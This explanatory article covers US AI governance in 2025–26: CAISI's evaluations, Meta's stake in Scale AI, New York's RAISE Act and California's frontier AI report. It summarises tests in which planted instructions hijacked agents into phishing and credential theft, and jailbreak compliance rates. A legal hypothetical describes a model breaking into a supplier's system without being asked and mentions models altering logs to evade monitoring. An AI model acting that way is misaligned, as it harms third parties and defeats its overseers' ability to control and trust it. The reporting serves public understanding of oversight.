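# AI governance in June 2025: CAISI, the RAISE Act, TRAIGA and the California report

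## Who tests AI models: the AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, and Meta buys into Scale AI

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks; ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. A law aimed at them has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. US lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26. Compute is a rough guide to danger at best, but a developer can estimate it in advance.

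President Joe Biden used that number in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above the threshold to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which left only the companies' voluntary commitments. Under Biden, the leading AI companies had agreed to share details of their models with the government and follow its testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

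California came closest to a binding law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded the same compute threshold and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol describing how they test for and reduce severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. In June 2025 no federal statute bound frontier developers, and Congress was debating whether to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. That month New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, Texas enacted a broader one, and California published an expert report that Newsom had requested after the veto. Before these state actions, on 3 June, the federal government renamed its main office for testing frontier models.

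### The institute and its new orders

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. MeriTalk summarised its mission as leading federal work on AI safety and trust and evaluating advanced models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that writes standards and has little role in enforcement. In August 2024 it signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Late that year, it and its British counterpart tested a new model from each company and published the results.

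Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which would stay within NIST. He was combative, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security for too long and that innovators would no longer face such limits. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's six tasks in calmer language, and about half of them would have suited the old institute. CAISI was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. It was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would develop testing methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland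 Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

The other tasks were new or newly worded. Evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Safety testing already covered those subjects, but the word "demonstrable" leaves less room for harms that nobody can yet produce in a laboratory, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The statement doesn't mention bias or discrimination. It also gave CAISI a role in trade and foreign policy. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments and help secure American dominance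 of technical standards.

Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. But he said Congress now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority to do the job (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote the day after the announcement that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. A month later Carvao was more critical, arguing that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competitiveness above all.

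### What CAISI did next

Carson was right that testing would continue. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, a 2025 policy document. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous request gives evaluators little idea of what it could do if someone got round the refusal. The agreements also allowed for work in classified settings, beyond the unclassified evaluations in Lutnick's statement.

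In its best-known published work on the new tasks, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025, using 19 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports larger gaps in security. Testers planted malicious instructions where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would encounter them, to see whether the agents would follow them instead of doing the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on American frontier models, and in the simulation the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for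 getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

These facts are useful to anyone thinking of building on DeepSeek. Lutnick also used them to promote American AI, presenting them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI counted how often the models echoed the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and did the same in December 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model echoed about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

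NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) is the best evidence that the politics did not distort CAISI's measurements. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. The report describes enough of the method for readers to judge why.

The team borrowed a technique from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ_i, and each task *j* a difficulty score δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

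p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chance of success approaches 100% as its ability rises further above the difficulty. The team estimated all the scores together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which let it rank every model on one scale. On a rescaled version, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

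The result is hard to dismiss as national bias. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, including some that developers could not have trained on, and V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. CAISI also published a finding that was unhelpful to the commerce secretary. It had reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but this time it found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

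On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The same agencies were to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The following week, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter from his office, *CAISI Letter* (2026). He accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, as far as possible, publish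 it. Budd argued that open findings help the whole research field and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses against insecure Chinese models.

The pause had at least one exception. On 23 July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model whose weights were about to become free to download. They tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, a model that anyone could soon download could attack a small and poorly defended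 company on its own, and the public learned this from a government laboratory within a week of the model's release. By November, ABC News reported, CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Each of the four reports above compared a Chinese developer's model with American models.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and that an official told reporters everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. In the autumn the centre changed its name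 again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Critics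 told ABC News that the centre might now soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble telling because the published reports were their main way to check.

CAISI has a weak legal basis as well as a small budget. Its tasks come from a secretary's statement and a presidential plan, and it gets access to models through agreements that developers enter voluntarily. The administration can compel developers to act. Straight Arrow News reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked national security and told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. But the department was using its own power, and CAISI's agreements give CAISI no similar power. The White House's framework for testing frontier models,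 finalised in August 2026, was also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Carvao's reading therefore holds up better than Carson's on what the testing was for, and it is strongest on public accountability. It is weaker on speed, because an administration that valued speed above everything would not have extended pre-release testing to three more companies, a step that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. Congress had a year and a half to meet Carson's condition about resources and authority, but the centre still had only $10 million and relied on goodwill.

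### Meta buys half of a test-maker

An office that small needs outside help to build its tests. One of its helpers was Scale AI, a San Francisco company. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI on 12 June 2025, nine days after Lutnick's announcement.

Scale's original business was data labelling, in which people mark up examples by hand for AI systems to learn from. To teach a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians, for example, workers draw boxes around them in thousands of street photographs, and the system learns to predict where the boxes go. For language models, Scale's workers help to refine the training data and test the results. Scale said it served every leading language model, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). A labelling company therefore learns much about what its customers are trying to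 teach their models and where those models fall short.

Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI at a valuation of more than $29 billion. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's effort to build "superintelligence" and took a small group of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him. He kept his seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Meta's shares in Scale carried no voting rights, according to Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*.

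The lawyers probably cared that Meta's shares carried no votes. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company planning a large acquisition of voting securities, meaning shares that carry a vote for directors, must notify the federal antitrust authorities and wait before closing. A buyer of non-voting shares generally doesn't have to file, whatever the price. The authorities can still act, because the Clayton Act forbids any purchase of stock, voting or not, that may substantially lessen competition. But they would have to open a case on their own initiative, probably after Meta had paid. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) noted that regulators might still object, and compared the deal to Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, in which a large company took a start-up's leaders and technology without buying the start-up.

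The sale was awkward for the testing of AI models because Scale and the AI Safety Institute had announced a partnership four months earlier, in February 2025. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. It lets Scale help write tests for AI models, but does not by itself make Scale an official tester of other companies' models. The first benchmark from the partnership, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described how it works.

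DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could yield a useful substance or a dangerous one. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The benchmark is meant to measure how far a model helps a novice and whether it declines to answer when it should. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. They mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

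If a developer owns half of the company that writes such a test, it could train its model to pass if it saw the questions early. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale withholds its questions because the test works only if no model has seen them. Even without a leak, an evaluator has reason to go easy on its largest shareholder or be harder on that shareholder's rivals, and small choices about wording and scoring can do either unintentionally. The concern is about incentives, not any known misconduct.

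Scale said in June 2025 that it remained an independent company and would keep serving its other customers. Fenkell pointed out that the government had chosen chemistry as the benchmark's subject and must analyse the results and make any decisions. These are real protections. The non-voting shares are a weaker protection than they look, because they keep Meta from electing Scale's directors, but one of those directors works for Meta. Scale also said that the deal would substantially expand its business with Meta, which could give it a reason to please Meta even though Meta has no votes. The government also has a tie to Scale through Kratsios, whom Lutnick invited to help run the testing centre and who was a Scale executive for the four years between Trump's terms.

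Axios warned on the day of the deal that rival developers might be wary of sharing data with a company so close to Meta. Within days, according to press reports at the time, Google was planning to take its work elsewhere and OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, despite the protections. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 14% of its staff. Meta meanwhile gathered its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer.

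Scale's customers could leave because they had other suppliers, but the government has fewer alternatives. In October 2026 Scale was offering to repeat the DualChem exercise in any field that officials cared about. A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they had chosen. It proposed a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that none would depend financially on the companies whose models it tests.

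## New York's RAISE Act

In March 2025 two New York Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, introduced a bill that would have made the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The sponsors removed the audit requirement before both houses of the legislature passed the bill on 12 June. The bill would still have required safety plans, which many developers had promised to write but no American law required.

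The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had support from both parties. Two of its 13 Senate sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans, and Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly's version. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, presented it as narrower and simpler than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after a deal that replaced much of its text. The June version is still the clearest record of what the legislature wanted.

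### Which models the June text covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. This cost covered only the final training run, not failed runs or earlier experiments. It was calculated at the average published rate for cloud computing when training began, so a company could not get below the threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

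A model also qualified if it was distilled from a frontier model and its own computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Developers often make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

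The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. The Act covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York, so being based in California did not exempt a company with users in New York.

Two hypothetical models, Oak and Elm, show how the tests fit together. Training Oak takes 3 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing. Oak is a frontier model, and training it is enough to make its maker a large developer. Training Elm takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but its maker uses newer, cheaper chips and spends $80 million, so Elm fails the cost test and the Act does not apply to it.

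Sapling is a small model distilled from Oak for $8 million, which makes it a frontier model whoever built it. If Oak's maker built it, every duty applies, but a start-up that has trained nothing else would have no duties, because its $8 million in spending is below the $100 million threshold. The distillation clause would therefore have kept large developers from leaving their cheap models out of their safety plans, but it would have covered a company that distilled someone else's model only if that company was already spending heavily.

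### What large developers had to do

The Act aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. When someone else inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

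In the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, which would fall below the threshold, while a plane with 110 would meet it. Bores answered that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster. He said the threshold set which extreme cases developers had to plan and test for, and that any number would have been a matter of choice.

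The Act required a large developer to implement a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, cybersecurity and testing, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy until five years after the model went out of use. It also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for such things as trade secrets, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The Act also required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

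The act's strictest rule banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had completed all the required paperwork. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for work such as training and evaluation, so the ban also covered some models never released to the public.

Developers then had to review the protocol every year and report each "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it. Critical harm was always an incident. So were four lesser events, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

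- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves
- a critical failure of the controls on a model
- unauthorised use of a model

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction. The Act did not give private citizens a right to sue.

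### The missing audit

The Assembly's press release on the bill mentioned third-party review, but the text that passed requires none. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an annual audit by an outside auditor with access to unredacted material. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying, assessed its internal controls and signed a report, which the developer would then have had to publish with redactions. The March version also protected employees who reported dangers.

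The sponsors amended the bill on 3 and 9 June, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), and the version that passed on 12 June had neither the audit provision nor the whistleblower section. MultiState reported worries about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

The June version also replaced percentage-based maximum penalties with fixed ones. In March the maximum was 5% of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later violations. In June these became $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

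Without the audit, the state would have had to judge a developer's safety work largely from the developer's own documents. Illinois later adopted the idea in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect in 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits.

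### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Much of the opposition concerned small companies. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo against the bill, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). On its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, the coalition warned that the Act would "crush small startups". The Act's text gives this little support, since a start-up that had not spent $100 million on frontier models had no duties. Zeff's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (2025) reported that Gounardes had designed the bill to avoid chilling start-ups or academic research.

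Open-source developers had a better argument. Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents them, wrote to the legislature's leaders. It objected to liability for later uses that a developer cannot control, and called operation counts an outdated trigger for regulation. The bill's rule about harm by other people partly met the objection about liability. But the protocol also had to cover whether someone could modify the model dangerously, and a developer that has published its weights cannot recall them if its tests turn out to be wrong. A cautious company might have stopped publishing weights, which would have hurt small firms that build on free models.

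The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the bill, estimated in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. The figures came from asking leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours, so they deserve little weight. Bores cited an opponent's estimate of one employee, apparently this one, in the Assembly debate. One more salary is a small expense for a company spending over $100 million on computing.

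Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that a coalition of industry groups still complained of "unworkable burdens". Bores replied that the major companies had already promised under Biden to do much of what the bill required. In August 2025 the sponsors said that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had shown the bill was feasible by signing the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*).

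Bores used two imaginary companies in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* to explain what a law adds if companies already do all this. One tests its model for six months, while the other tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its own testing to three months next time, and then to two. A legal minimum prevents these cuts only if it applies to the testing itself, and the June text let each developer write its own protocol. The ban on unreasonably risky deployment was the part that could have stopped a company from releasing a model too soon.

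Critics also found the bill vague. AI agents often take steps that nobody asked for, and an employee's stolen password could amount to unauthorised use. The requirement of demonstrable evidence would have excluded most such events, but a developer would have had 72 hours to decide which ones. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, gave clearer examples, such as the theft of a dangerous model, but did not explain which events would count. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* later objected that the attorney general would decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court, but a company planning a release would have had no ruling to guide it.

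Some legislators preferred a single federal law to different rules in each state. Bores agreed that a federal law would be welcome, but Congress was then considering a ban on state AI laws and had no safety standard to replace them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found in February 2026 that state rules on frontier AI had not come into conflict as feared, because New York's final text closely followed California's. Illinois has since added audit requirements, so the finding may not hold for long.

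### How the governor changed the law

New York's legislature customarily holds a bill until the governor asks for it, and Hochul did not receive this one until 9 December. The industry campaigned against it in the meantime. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

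Hochul could also negotiate a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that the legislature agrees to pass in return for the governor's signature. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's new law, SB 53. Her compromise with Bores took much of its wording from SB 53 but kept several of New York's own provisions. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, a week after Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The follow-up bill, S8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

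| | June 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
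| Deployment ban | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or any of four lesser events that show an increased risk of it | Harm from a catastrophic risk; weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills; some deception of the developer by a model |
| Internal-use reports | None | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
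| Regulator | Attorney general, with the homeland security division receiving documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general sues |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue test changes who bears the main duties. A young company that spends $300 million on a model before it has any customers would have faced every duty in the June text. Under the final text, it must publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general's penalty clause mentions only large developers. Among the invented models, Elm now counts because the cost test was removed. Sapling no longer counts if its own training stays below 10^26 operations.

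With the ban gone, the final law relies on developers to keep their own commitments. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the new name for the safety protocol, and can be fined for breaking it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any.

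The New York State Senate's published text of S8828 is stronger in some places. It counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe, alongside weapons and autonomous crime. It also lets the new office add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

### A break-in under both texts

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. The model finds an employee's login details, uses them to enter a supplier's computer system without being asked, and copies some files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. No court has interpreted either of the two texts, so the analysis that follows is one reading of them.

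Under the June text, the developer would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The model broke into outside systems without a user's request, which is fair evidence of an increased risk of autonomous crime on a larger scale. A lawyer for the developer could reply that a small theft of files is weak evidence of the risk of a billion-dollar disaster. The attorney general could also have argued that the company was deploying the model at unreasonable risk by continuing to use it, and asked a court to stop it.

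Under the final text, the developer probably has no incident to report, because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophic risk materialized. The 72-hour deadline would apply only if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, for example by altering logs, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Openly taking a password would not be enough.

The office might still learn of the break-in from a quarterly summary if the developer's risk assessment covered it, but the public would not, because those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasised that incident reports are also exempt. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

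### Preparing for January 2027

The new office, called DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul was also considering requiring a "kill switch". In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second RAISE Act that would bring back independent audits, this time by state-licensed auditors, and might limit the computing power companies use.

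DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register. They must give their names, addresses and contacts, disclose their main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a business with $500 million in revenue. In *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Chip Dispatch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to register.

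## California's report on frontier AI policy

SB 53, the California law from which New York borrowed, grew out of a report published on 17 June 2025, five days after the RAISE Act passed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules based on a scientific analysis of what AI systems can do. He asked three people to prepare that analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Twenty other people, most of them academics, helped write the report.

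*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered principles that legislators could use in writing a bill, but took no side on any existing one. Newsom, however, released the report as a rebuke to the moratorium then before Congress, according to *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025).

### Why act before the evidence is complete

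By 2025 researchers had good evidence that people used AI for scams and fake sexual images, and that models could be biased or leak private information. The evidence was growing but incomplete for the most severe risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Some experts thought such harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

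Legislators therefore faced what an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early might be useless, but by the time there was proof, the harm might already have happened, perhaps irreversibly. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that policy start by producing evidence. Under their approach, which they called "trust but verify", a law can rely on developers' expertise, because developers know more about their models than anyone else, but it should also make them publish what they find and let outsiders check it.

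The California Report on Frontier AI Policy urges legislators to consider simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as recorded harm. It reasons that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. For each risk, it says legislators should ask how much AI adds to the danger from older technology, such as search engines.

The California report bases its case for checking companies' claims mostly on the history of tobacco and oil. In the 1950s independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the cigarette makers' own research found the same link, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal rules kept states from doing more. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew and ended in a 1998 settlement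 worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Those forecasts also show why simulations matter, since most of the damage they predicted had not yet happened.

The report draws a different lesson, about timing, from the history of the internet. The designers of the early protocols wrote them for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines online. He could not stop it from spreading, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses built on the internet. The group concluded that safety is easiest to add early, and that if legislators write no rules,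 judges will apply old laws to the new technology after something has gone wrong.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledged limits to these comparisons. It did not accuse AI companies of having the tobacco companies' motives, and it noted that many had published safety plans voluntarily. A developer can test a model in isolation and control its release, which the internet's designers could not do. The report's examples of successful regulation, such as seat belts and building codes, have limits too. Officials can enforce a building code within a state's borders, and drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

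The choice of cases is another weakness, because the danger turned out to be real in all of the main ones, which makes early action look wise in hindsight. A fairer test would include technologies that people feared and regulated heavily for little benefit. This problem weakens the argument for disclosure less than it would weaken a case for strict rules, because a needless disclosure rule creates some paperwork, while a needless ban can deprive society of a useful product.

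### Four ways to produce evidence

**Public disclosure** came first because developers were revealing little. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by Bommasani and other researchers that graded 14 large developers on how much they published. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 32% for the sources of training data, 31% for measures to reduce risks and 15% for downstream impact, which includes who uses a model and for what. The average overall score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in the next edition, in December 2025, but the researchers had changed the questions and some of the companies.

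Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to say more about all these subjects, and about their security and testing before release. This included how long outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what it forbade them to publish.

**Third-party evaluation** was meant to catch problems that developers miss or choose not to disclose. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and their backgrounds are more varied. The group also wanted evaluators to have no commercial ties to developers. Scale AI would have trouble meeting that standard for Meta's models. But many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so a researcher who found a flaw risked losing access or being sued. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, which would legally protect good-faith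 testing as it does for security researchers. The group agreed and added that findings should be passed on to other developers, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

Whistleblower protection would help when a company hides something. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts, but a developer that ignores its own safety plan may not be breaking any law. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" suggested that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of such risks. It also raised the question of whether to cover contractors, which would improve accountability but make compliance more expensive.

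**Adverse event reporting** follows a practice from medicine and aviation, where authorities collect reports of injuries, malfunctions and near misses to find patterns. The group recommended requiring reports from developers and inviting them from users. It advised defining reportable events narrowly at first, because other systems had collected so many trivial reports that officials missed the important ones. Officials would review the reports regularly and could receive the power to widen the definition. The group also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and can report only what they are equipped to notice.

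### The objections to disclosure

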